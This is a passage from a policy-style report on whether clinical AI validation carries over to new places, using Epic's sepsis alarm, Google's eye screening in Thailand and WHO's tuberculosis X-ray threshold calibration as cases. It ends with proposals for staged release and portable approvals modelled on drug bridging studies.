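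Part of the gap between the two AUCs arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of two federal health agencies and ignored scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that was less useful to hospitals. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore combines the effect of changing the definition with the effect of moving the model. Separating the two would require applying Michigan's definition to Epic's original patients too.

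Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

The company also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers had reported that only 7% of sepsis patients were missed by clinicians but caught by the alarm. These seem to be the same patients, since 7% of the roughly 2,700 stays with sepsis is about 190. Finding them would have taken about 6,900 alarms, or 38 for each extra patient. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long staff need to check an alarm and whether they keep checking after the first few dozen.

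### Scores that followed the doctors

A later Michigan study showed how much the timing of data entry matters. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an analysis of 77,000 adults whose scores the hospital had already recorded. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers used scores from the whole stay, 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

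All three calculations covered the same hospital and the same software. When a doctor suspects sepsis, they order tests and antibiotics, those orders enter the record, and the score rises. The model then looks accurate, but its score mostly reflects what doctors already suspect.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in Houston. Their paper, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Only 14.7% of sepsis cases followed an alarm within six hours, and half of the alarms for patients with sepsis came after it had begun. The researchers suspect that their mostly Hispanic and Black population differed from the one Epic used, but this is a guess, because they don't report the alarm's accuracy by ethnic group.

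There is better evidence that sicker patients make the task harder. Researchers compared the first version's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters. It did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The patient mix can also change while the system stays in the same hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports a jump in alarms when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

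### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a standard research definition of sepsis, called Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. All four had retrained it first.

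| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory, Georgia | MetroHealth, Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The new version did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.90.

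But the thresholds vary widely between sites even after retraining. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, though the table doesn't give the exact figure. Michigan and Oregon, the two sites whose hospitals are all specialist referral centres, had the lowest AUCs. More of their patients developed sepsis in hospital, where it is harder to distinguish from their other illnesses.

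The last row of the table covers patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving, before the laboratory had returned a blood count. The researchers left these patients out because Epic advises against using scores from that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught about 42% of all cases. The speed of a hospital's laboratory therefore affects how many patients the alarm can help.

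Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a retrained second version of the alarm at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing the scores to staff. Across the same 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, and the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on which of three common definitions they used. Two hospitals using different definitions could therefore report quite different results for an alarm that worked equally well in both.

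Under Sepsis-3, the AUC didn't fall when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, another test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, so the new version may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

The most pessimistic recent result comes from Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals near Boston. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version there without retraining it (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). When they used each patient's highest relevant score, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86. But nurses see a series of scores and cannot know which will be the highest. When the researchers instead tested each prediction against whether sepsis followed within eight hours,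 the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every correct one.

Many hospitals silence repeated alarms to spare their staff. In the Tufts data, silencing them for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53, because an early false alarm could suppress a useful later one. Retraining might have helped, since Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 over eight hours with a retrained model. But the two teams calculated their figures differently, so retraining may not explain the whole gap.

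The older results still matter because many hospitals have not upgraded. In August 2025, 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first, according to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues.

### What happened to patients

An inaccurate alarm can still help if staff respond to it well. In 2019 MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to usual sepsis care or to the same care with the first version's alarm, which appeared in the patient's record and also went to a pharmacist. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* that the typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alarm and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alarm group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5), and the hospital did not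 use more antibiotics overall.

This was the same version that had done badly at Michigan. The results are compatible because the Michigan study measured how well the scores predicted sepsis, while the Cleveland trial measured what happened when a particular team used them. MetroHealth used the alarm only in the emergency department, sent one alert per patient and let a pharmacist decide what to do next. Tarabichi told Relias Media that the care team, not the tool, had saved lives. The trial can't separate the benefit of the score from that of involving a pharmacist, so a hospital that installs the software without the pharmacist shouldn't expect the same results.

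A newer study, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), compared a 14-month period before one health system showed clinicians the model's scores with a four-month period afterwards. In the later period, 1.21% of inpatients died, against an expected 1.82%.

Other changes in the patients or their care probably contributed to this reduction in deaths. Sepsis is responsible for about a third of American hospital deaths, so to reduce all deaths by a third on its own, the alarm would have had to prevent nearly every death from sepsis. The result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

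### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness if the damage isn't treated in time. Fudzilla reported that Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and a confirmed result could take up to ten weeks. Google's software could give one in ten minutes, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

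Google and its Thai partners tested the software on local data. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. This was a much better start than relying on tests from another country. But all the images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess, so the comparison could not show what would happen to patients with unclear photographs.

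Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The eye-screening software required image quality that clinics with few resources often could not achieve. Engadget describes nurses photographing dozens of patients as fast as they could in poor light. TechRecipe, another technology news site, reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images and that poor internet connections slowed image uploads.

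Rejecting a blurred photograph is sensible, because a confident wrong answer could lead to someone losing their sight. But the patient still needs an answer, and the clinic may have to refer them to a specialist. Suppose 1,000 people attend, 10% have disease that needs treatment, and the software rejects photographs from 200 of the 1,000. If it finds 90% of the disease among the other 800 and clears 95% of the healthy patients, it refers 108 people. If the clinic also refers the 200 whose photographs were rejected, there are 308 referrals, about two-thirds of them because of bad photographs. Reading every accepted photograph perfectly would only reduce the total to 280, so better lighting, by reducing rejections, could prevent far more specialist appointments than a better algorithm.

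In the later trial, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested the software live in the national programme and compared it with retina specialists who also read the photographs. The software found 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, and the specialists found 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without such disease. The software clearly still read images well when used in ordinary Thai clinics.

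These figures leave out some patients. According to *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning*, which analysed some of the trial's participants, the trial excluded anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph. It also excluded people already diagnosed with severe disease. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues warn that large screening programmes must account for workflow and social conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial, likewise says that automation could make large-scale screening cheaper if clinics integrate it properly into their practice.

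So the accuracy of image reading held up better than the surrounding workflow, at least for usable photographs. But a health ministry needs to know the share of all patients who get a correct answer in time to act on it. If the software accepts 80% of patients' photographs and is right about 95% of those, only 76% of patients get a correct answer from it. A published accuracy of 95% would be true but would leave out the 20% of patients whose photographs were too poor to accept.

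The sepsis alarm had more trouble than the eye-screening system with prediction itself. One likely reason is that a specialist can check an eye program against the same photograph it read, whereas a diagnosis of sepsis depends partly on what doctors order and when. Staff also create much of the sepsis model's data while treating the patient, so the data can change when a doctor is worried. Retinal photographs can be blurred, but they aren't affected in this way.

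Google has since licensed the system to Perceptra. The plan is to support about 1 million free screenings in poorer Thai communities over ten years, an average of 100,000 a year in a country where Google says 6 million people have diabetes. A search found no published results from this programme, so it is unclear whether the clinics have solved the problems with lighting and connections.

### What a hospital could learn before and after switching on

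A hospital can test software on stored records before anyone relies on it, but some causes of failure appear only in live use.

| Cause | Sepsis alarm | Eye screening | Test that would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | Weaker results among sicker patients | No clear effect in the published results | Stored local records |
| Definition of the outcome | Different AUCs from the same scores | Probably minor, since specialists grade the photographs | Stored records, using each definition |
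| Timing of data entry | Scores rise after doctors act | Slow uploads delay results | Stored records with accurate times for sepsis; a live trial for uploads |
| Equipment | Late blood counts leave no usable score | Poor light and low-quality photographs | Stored records, if they include missing results and rejected photographs |
| Staff behaviour | Staff may ignore or silence alarms | Nurses hurry, and patients may miss referrals | Live trial |

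Michigan's researchers found most of what went wrong with the first sepsis model in records the hospital already had, so those problems could have been found in advance. The first eye-screening test also used local records, but it left out some of the photographs nurses had taken, which hid the main problem. Including them all would have given some warning, although nurses might still take worse photographs under the pressure of a live screening day.

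Silent running is a useful step between the two. In a silent run, such as the one at Mass General Brigham, the software scores current patients but staff don't see the results. This shows whether data arrive in time and how many alarms staff would face, without affecting anyone's care. It can't show whether nurses would keep responding after many alarms in one shift.

It is best to do this before staff see the alarms, because the alarms can change the data. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders help determine whether the patient counts as having sepsis. The software could then appear more accurate because doctors had responded to its alarms. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found no noticeable change in sepsis rates at their four sites, but this is only partly reassuring because those hospitals had already been using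 the older alarm.

A live trial doesn't have to be large. MetroHealth's took five months and fewer than 600 patients to detect a difference in how quickly patients got antibiotics. A trial of that size could easily miss a rare harm, and its result would apply only to the way the hospital used the software. If MetroHealth stopped sending alarms to a pharmacist at night, the trial would no longer be evidence that the night service worked.

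## Tuberculosis X-ray software: one product with a threshold set for each country

At four American health systems, Epic's sepsis alarm needed thresholds between 14 and 37 to catch the same share of cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) expects the right threshold for software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays to vary similarly between countries, so it assesses products centrally and advises each programme to set its own. Tuberculosis programmes have had to work out in detail how to adjust a validated product for a new population, although no regulatory sandbox is involved.

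### From X-ray to laboratory test

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. People who score above the threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test, often Xpert, which detects the DNA of the bacterium. The score ranks people by suspicion of tuberculosis and is not the probability that they have it. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) describes the screening of 52,835 people in Uganda with a CAD program called qXR. Among those tested, 24% of people who scored 0.9 or more had a positive Xpert result, compared with 3% of people who scored between 0.5 and 0.59.

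WHO (2021) said that programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. This recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. It covers screening, which looks for disease in a chosen group whether or not people have symptoms, and triage, which decides who needs further tests among people who may be ill. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a later guideline.

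The 2021 recommendation drew on data about three products. In June 2025 WHO announced that six products had met its standards in an independent evaluation, and repeated that anyone who screens positive needs a confirmatory test before treatment (EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025). According to the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026), the six include CAD4TB from Delft Imaging and Genki from DeepTek. The evaluation behind WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025) gave separate results for screening in communities and in health facilities.

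In September 2026 WHO (2026) extended prequalification, its scheme for checking the quality of health products, to tuberculosis screening technologies. Prequalification does not license a product in any country. WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices* describes the assessment of computer-aided detection software as a pilot. Its technical specification, *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software*, sets minimum performance requirements, and WHO can remove a product that fails to comply. Prequalification could spare a health ministry from reviewing every program itself, but the ministry would still have to choose a threshold.

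### Why the right threshold differs

A WHO evidence review found that accuracy varied substantially between settings, even with the same program and threshold. WHO's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, gives several reasons. People who go to a clinic because they feel ill tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see on an X-ray. Screening in a village also finds people at an early stage, whose scores are lower, so a threshold chosen at a clinic may miss them. Tuberculosis is harder to see in people with HIV because they tend to have fewer cavities in their lungs. Other lung diseases can raise the scores of people who don't have tuberculosis.

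Previous tuberculosis can leave scars that the software mistakes for active disease. In Uganda, 48% of people previously treated for tuberculosis scored at least 0.5, compared with 5% of everyone else. Some of them had the disease again, but a country with many former patients would need far more tests at the same threshold. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, also conclude that unnecessary testing falls heavily on former patients.

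Early comparisons of products mostly covered people with symptoms. Qin, Sander and colleagues (2019) evaluated three programs at several sites in *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection*, and in 2021 Qin and another team compared five in Dhaka. The review *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* reports two tests in populations with very different HIV rates. In Karachi, where nearly all of the 2,370 participants were HIV-negative, older versions of qXR and CAD4TB each found 93% of cases and correctly cleared 75% and 69%, respectively, of people without the disease. In Lesotho and South Africa, where 48% of 1,392 participants had HIV, a newer version of CAD4TB correctly cleared 68% of people without the disease at a threshold that found 90% of cases.

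The software worked about equally well in both places, which is encouraging. But these results don't show that one threshold would have worked in both, and the newer version may have made up for harder cases.

The problem with thresholds is clearer in community screening. In Uganda, at the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5, the software caught an estimated 79% of cases and cleared 95% of people without tuberculosis. At a threshold of 0.1, it caught an estimated 90% of cases but cleared only 84% of people without the disease. Sung and colleagues also cite a South African survey in which researchers had to lower a threshold to 0.18 to catch 90% of cases.

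Published figures can also differ because researchers count different people. In three earlier studies, qXR cleared from under 50% to 62% of people without tuberculosis when set to catch 90% of cases. Those studies included only people with laboratory results, who had symptoms or abnormal X-rays. The Ugandan estimate includes the healthy majority, who are much easier to clear. A ministry that compared these percentages directly could conclude that the software suits Uganda unusually well, when most of the gap comes from who was counted.

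### One threshold in two populations

Younger and older Ugandans can stand in for the populations of two countries. The table shows how many tests each threshold would need and how many cases those tests would find. Its totals are sums of the counts that Sung and colleagues published for people with a valid Xpert result.

| Threshold | Tests, under 40 | Cases found, under 40 | Tests, 40 and over | Cases found, 40 and over |
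|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,999 | 193 | 5,220 | 189 |
| 0.3 | 1,029 | 182 | 2,846 | 172 |
| 0.5 | 750 | 170 | 1,880 | 157 |
| 0.8 | 499 | 156 | 1,025 | 137 |
| 0.9 | 402 | 150 | 746 | 122 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the programme finds 88% of known cases in the younger group and 83% in the older group. The groups differ much more in cost. Finding one case takes about 4 tests in the younger group and 12 in the older one, or $57 and $156 at the WHO toolkit's assumed price of $13 a test.

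Suppose each group has its own programme with money for about 1,000 tests. The younger group's programme can afford a threshold of 0.3 and finds 94% of known cases. The older group's programme must set its threshold at 0.8 and finds 72%. If the older group's programme used 0.3 instead, it would need nearly three times its budget. If the younger group's programme used 0.8, it would leave half its tests unused and miss 26 more people with tuberculosis.

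The real percentages would be lower in both groups. Nobody with a score below 0.1 had a test, and in the first five months the programme also skipped many people with scores between 0.1 and 0.49.

A single programme could use separate thresholds for different groups of people. Sung and colleagues tried this by setting the threshold for each combination of age and sex at the score where about 2% of people would test positive. The thresholds ranged from 0.47 for men under 40 to 0.89 for women aged 40 and over. This raised the share of cases found to 76.9%, from 75.0% with a single threshold that cleared the same share of healthy people. Separate thresholds add almost no burden, but the gain was small and not statistically significant in several of the researchers' checks. Lowering the overall threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 had a much larger effect but required many more tests.

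### How to set a local threshold

Under the WHO toolkit, a programme first decides exactly whom it will screen and where. Patients at a city hospital, miners and rural villagers may each need a separate study. The programme then collects X-rays and laboratory results from a representative sample of that group. It must also do laboratory tests on people whose X-rays look normal, because otherwise it cannot know how many cases the software misses.

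To do this, the programme can enrol everyone who comes for screening, or it can combine stored records of known patients with a sample of people who don't have the disease. The second way is quicker and needs fewer tests. But clinic records may come from sicker people than screening would find. If so, the software will appear more sensitive than it would be in screening, and the programme may set its threshold too high.

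Next, staff enter the scores and laboratory results into WHO's online tool, along with the size of the population, the price of a test and the prevalence of tuberculosis, which affects how many alarms are false. For every possible threshold, the tool calculates how many cases the programme would miss, how many people it would test unnecessarily and what the tests would cost. Plotting missed cases against the number of tests shows how many more cases the programme would find with each increase in the budget.

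The programme then chooses a threshold it can afford. A low threshold makes sense if a radiologist reviews the flagged X-rays before anyone orders a laboratory test. A higher one may be better if people have already been through another screening step and every flagged X-ray leads straight to a test.

WHO advises that, after launch, programmes keep comparing the software's results with laboratory tests and human readings, and track the share of X-rays that need follow-up. If that share suddenly changes, the programme may be reaching different people, or the supplier may have updated the software.

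An update can make the old threshold wrong even if the new version separates sick people from healthy people more reliably. Suppose, with invented scores, that the old version gives most early cases a score of about 55 and the new one gives them about 35. A programme that keeps its threshold at 50 will stop testing most of these people. In a 2023 paper on CAD4TB updates, Fehr and others called for caution by users and regulation by authorities because different versions needed different thresholds.

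Programmes can prepare for software changes at low cost by planning to reuse participants' anonymised X-rays. WHO's model study plan covers this reuse in the information given to participants. Staff can run the stored X-rays through the new version, compare its scores with the old laboratory results and choose a new threshold without testing anyone again.

### What a new threshold cannot fix

The full procedure is expensive. Where 2% of people have tuberculosis, WHO estimates that a study testing everyone needs 6,900 to 19,200 participants, depending on the software's sensitivity. At $13 each, the tests alone would cost about $90,000 to $250,000. At prices CHAI helped negotiate in 2026, a year's software licence costs $2,500 to $2,850 per X-ray machine. A charity with one van could not justify spending so much on a study, though a national programme with hundreds of machines could. In *Computer-aided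 detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*, Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs (2024) suggest using data from existing prevalence surveys, which would avoid much of the cost where a recent survey exists.

Even a very large study can leave the number of missed cases uncertain. In Uganda, 83% of participants scored below 0.1 and had no laboratory test. The estimate that a threshold of 0.5 caught 79% of cases is based on assuming that 0.1% of these untested people had tuberculosis. If 0.3% did, the software caught 66%.

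Moving the threshold also can't change the order in which the software ranks people. Suppose a patient with HIV and tuberculosis scores 0.05, the same as thousands of healthy people. A threshold low enough to catch that patient would also send nearly all of them for testing. If 0.1% of Ugandans with scores below 0.1 had tuberculosis, finding each case among them would take about 1,000 tests and cost $13,000. It would be better to offer a laboratory test to people at high risk whatever their X-ray score, or to try another program.

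A programme therefore needs a criterion for rejecting a product. WHO's minimum target for a highly sensitive screening test, cited by Sung and colleagues, is to detect at least 90% of cases and correctly rule out the disease in at least 60% of people without it. If no threshold achieves both in a representative local study, the programme should probably choose different software or a different screening method.

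A locally calibrated threshold can still be unsafe because a programme may choose it to fit its budget. In the example above, the older group's programme chose the best threshold it could afford and still missed more than a quarter of known cases. A health ministry that reports its threshold should therefore also report how many cases it expects to miss.

### What programmes do

A search found no count of how many programmes calibrate their software. The Stop TB Partnership, an international network of tuberculosis organisations, lists four strategies. A programme can set a threshold and leave it alone, adjust it when problems arise, recalibrate it in repeated small steps, or carry out the full study in the WHO toolkit.

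Médecins Sans Frontières adjusted its threshold during screening in Tondo, a poor and crowded district of Manila. Min (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, reports that the team started with a CAD4TB threshold of 25 out of 100 because it expected this to refer about 35% of people for testing, as the radiologists on site had done. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later the team raised it to 32. The project screened 14,739 people in about a year and found 633 cases.

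This approach was practical, and the team kept checking its results. Carnimeo reports in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* that staff in Tondo found the software increased their screening capacity, and that managers stressed the need to understand its limits when setting thresholds. But matching the radiologists' referral rate doesn't show that the software refers the right people, because two readers can each refer 35% of patients and disagree about many of them.

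The last increase in the threshold may also have caused the programme to miss cases. Before it, the programme referred 32.6% of people and found tuberculosis in 4.9% of those screened. Afterwards it referred fewer than 25% and found tuberculosis in 4.2%. For every 1,000 people screened, that is at least 76 fewer referrals and 7 fewer cases found. If the new threshold caused the whole decline in cases found, the programme avoided about 11 tests for each case it missed, saving roughly $140 at WHO's assumed price. The decline could also have another cause, such as the programme moving to streets where fewer people were ill.

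Testing a random sample of people below the threshold would help settle this. Roughly 10,000 people in Tondo scored too low for a referral. If the team had tested 500 of them, for about $6,500, and found no cases, the upper limit, by the rule of three, would be about 60 missed cases among the 10,000. That would be good evidence that the team was finding at least nine in ten of the cases Xpert could detect.

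## What conditions a portable approval should carry

In the eight cases, authorities, hospitals and investors relied on very different kinds of results from elsewhere.

| Case | Result from elsewhere, and who relied on it | Differences in the new place | Local check | Later findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK fintech sandbox | Admission to the sandbox; some foreign investors seem to have relied on it | Customers, law, no sandbox limits | None found | More funding, but no published data on harm |
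| Global Financial Innovation Network | None; each authority decided for itself | Licensing rules, need for local partners | Separate screening and supervision | 2 of 82 applications led to a live test |
| EU AI Act | Exit reports; assessors in every member state must consider them | Language, population, strictness of officials | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems | No known use in a second country |
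| Utah prescription renewals | None so far | Patient mix, pharmacy records, licensing law | None yet | No evidence from a second state |
| Tesla driver assistance | Dutch provisional approval; 11 other European countries | Ice, hills, speeding habits | Mostly document review | Lower speed settings, but no published results by country |
| British device plan | US, Canadian and Australian approvals; British approved bodies would rely on them | Patients, scanners, staffing | Short check, plus a comparison of patients for some software | None, because the routes have not opened |
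| Sepsis alarm and eye screening | Developers' tests; American hospitals and Thai clinics | Sicker patients, timing of records, poor photographs | Stored local records, then studies in live use | Many missed sepsis cases and unusable photographs |
| Tuberculosis X-ray software | WHO's evaluation; national programmes and charities | HIV, earlier tuberculosis, stage of disease | Local threshold, sometimes with laboratory tests | The right threshold varied widely |

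The hospitals, eye clinics and tuberculosis programmes found the most specific faults. They checked the software's output against the correct answers for local people, while officials in the other cases mostly compared documents and rules.

A portable approval is one that an authority elsewhere accepts in whole or in part. The approval should state its scope and report its evidence separately for each group and site. The receiving authority should compare the old and new settings, require a local test in proportion to the risk, adjust the product's configuration and release it in stages. Afterwards, authorities should share incident reports, and they should review the approval when it expires or the software changes.

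### Scope and evidence

An approval should state which software version, users, population and level of supervision it covers. Otherwise, a second authority may assume that a result achieved with doctors checking every decision, as in Utah's first phase, also applies to software working alone. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which covers AI devices that manufacturers intend to update, is a partial precedent. The agency recommends that labels describe the current version's performance and the data behind each change. A precise scope can shrink a manufacturer's market, because a program tested only on adults would need more evidence before a hospital could use it on children.

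Results for each group let an authority recalculate the average for its own population, and results for each site show how much performance varies. Suppose a program finds 90% of cases on average across ten hospitals. If every hospital's figure is between 88% and 92%, an eleventh hospital will probably get a similar result. If the figures range from 70% to 99%, the average is a poor forecast for any one hospital. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that we should expect such variation, because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time.

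The study of Epic's sepsis alarm in four health systems is a precedent for publishing each site's results. The main drawback is the risk to privacy and commercial secrecy. If only three people in a test belong to some group, publishing their results could identify them, so the originating authority might have to merge small groups or share the figures confidentially.

Authorities have no common format for evidence of this kind. Singh and colleagues compared the main standards and laws relevant to AI sandboxes, from the EU AI Act to industrial safety standards, and found none with a dedicated format for paired results from a simulator and the real world, although several covered related tasks such as validating a simulation. They propose a minimum evidence package that would record the scope and intended setting, link each measurement to the tests the firm ran, and include the decision about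 remaining risks. Each authority would then apply its own law to the same record. They suggest testing the format by assessing one preserved set of tests under several sets of rules.

The record would also have to include failed tests. Singh and colleagues point out that an exit report can mislead by omitting them, even if everything in it is genuine.

A shared format would help less if every sandbox ran different tests. Buscemi and colleagues say that AI tests lack standardisation, which makes their results laborious to combine. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank at a law firm, wants AI Act sandboxes to align their evaluation criteria and recognise one another. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025) also recommends publishing exit reports or summaries of them. These steps would make a report easier to use in other countries, though the countries' populations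 would still differ.

### How drug regulators use bridging studies

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A medicine may need a different dose in a new population, but repeating every trial is slow and expensive. In the 1990s, regulators and drug companies from the EU, Japan and the US agreed on a guideline, ICH E5. It lets a regulator ask for a bridging study, a limited local study that checks whether foreign results apply to the local population. The European Medicines Agency published the European text as *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998).

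The regulator first checks whether the foreign trials meet its own standards, then whether the results apply to its population. It considers people's biology, such as their genes, and their surroundings, such as local medical practice. A medicine is more likely to behave differently in the new population if genes affect how quickly people break it down, or if a small change in dose has a large effect. A difference is less likely if a wide range of doses is safe and effective.

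If the medicine is insensitive to differences between populations and medical practice is similar, the regulator may need no bridging study. If the medicine is sensitive to those differences and the populations differ, a short study of its effect on the body can be enough, provided that medical practice is similar and local doctors know the class of drug. A controlled clinical trial is usually necessary if the right dose is in doubt, medical practice differs or the class of drug is unfamiliar.

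For example, the dose of rosuvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, has to change between populations. Studies found that people of Asian ancestry had about twice as much of the drug in their blood as white people taking the same dose. Too much can damage the muscles, so doctors in the US are advised to start Asian patients on 5 mg a day, the lowest dose in the usual range of 5 to 40 mg.

Under the logic of E5, a regulator in Asia would not have to repeat the large foreign trials of such a drug. It could ask the company to give local patients several different doses and measure their cholesterol and the level of the drug in their blood. EMA lists cholesterol among the measurements that can stand in for a longer-term outcome. If a lower dose had benefits and side effects similar to those of the foreign dose, the regulator could often accept the foreign evidence with the dose adjusted. If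 the study did not confirm that the drug was safe and effective, the company would need to run further trials.

One successful bridging study is usually enough to show that the drug works, but it may be too small to resolve a safety concern. EMA says about 300 patients are generally needed to assess serious harms that affect around 1% of people, which is consistent with the rule of three.

Software makers could ask the same questions in the same order, but they would probably need local studies more often. The data a program receives depend on local equipment and on what staff choose to record, whereas a tablet contains the same chemical everywhere.

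### Comparing settings and testing locally

The receiving authority should compare the two settings, including the people, equipment, routines and supervision, before it asks for a test. Finland's questions about ice and overtaking are a precedent. The comparison takes little more than experts' time, and it can show which test is worth running.

It is much harder to show by comparison alone that no test is needed. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are.

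The amount of testing should depend on how much harm an error could do and how easily staff could correct it. For a program that suggests appointment times, the comparison and a way to report problems might be enough. For one that reads X-rays, an authority could require a test on stored local scans, followed by silent running. Software that acts before a person checks its decision should first have to pass a supervised live test.

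Suppose a screening program found 90% of cases abroad, and a health ministry wants good evidence that it will find at least 85% at home. The approximate number of confirmed cases needed is

number of cases = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 139

Here 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval, 0.90 and 0.10 are the expected shares of cases found and missed, and 0.05 is the gap between 90% and 85%. If the program finds 90% of the 139 cases, the interval runs from about 85% to 95%.

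To find 139 cases, the ministry would have to screen about 13,900 people if 1% of them have the disease, or 1,390 if 10% do. Everyone screened needs a reliable test, including people the program clears. At the $13 per laboratory test that WHO assumes for tuberculosis, testing would cost about $181,000 at the 1% rate and $18,000 at the 10% rate.

Even 139 cases may not be enough. If the program's true sensitivity is exactly 90%, it would narrowly miss the target by chance in about half of studies that size. With about 300 cases, it would have a four-in-five chance of passing, but at 1% prevalence the ministry would have to screen 30,000 people to find that many. The ministry would have to screen even more to get equally precise results for men and women separately.

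The calculation also assumes that every case has a clear right answer, which is often untrue for a medical chatbot. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes a discussion paper in which the FDA acknowledges this problem. The agency thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for testing on a representative sample to be practical. For these products, authorities may have to allow only narrow uses at first and rely more on supervision and monitoring.

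### Local settings, staged release and shared reports

Hospitals should also use the local test to choose settings, as tuberculosis programmes do when they calibrate their thresholds. A single fixed threshold would prevent this, so the approval could instead give a permitted range and state what evidence a hospital needs to choose a value within it. This would mean more work for local staff. It would also make results harder to compare, because two hospitals running the same version could have quite different error rates.

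Release should happen in stages, starting with a small group and a rule for when to stop. Utah's plan to reduce doctors' checks in phases is a precedent for the stages, but its contract sets no pass marks. A hospital could, for example, let a program handle 200 patients with a doctor checking every decision, and pause if the doctors catch four or more serious errors. The hospital would then have about a 2% chance of pausing if the true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, and about an 85% chance if it is 3%.

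It is best to write the rule before launch, because people who have spent months installing a system may be tempted to explain away the fourth error. Staged release takes more staff time and delays the full benefit. A test on 200 patients also can't rule out rare harms, so authorities need to share incident reports.

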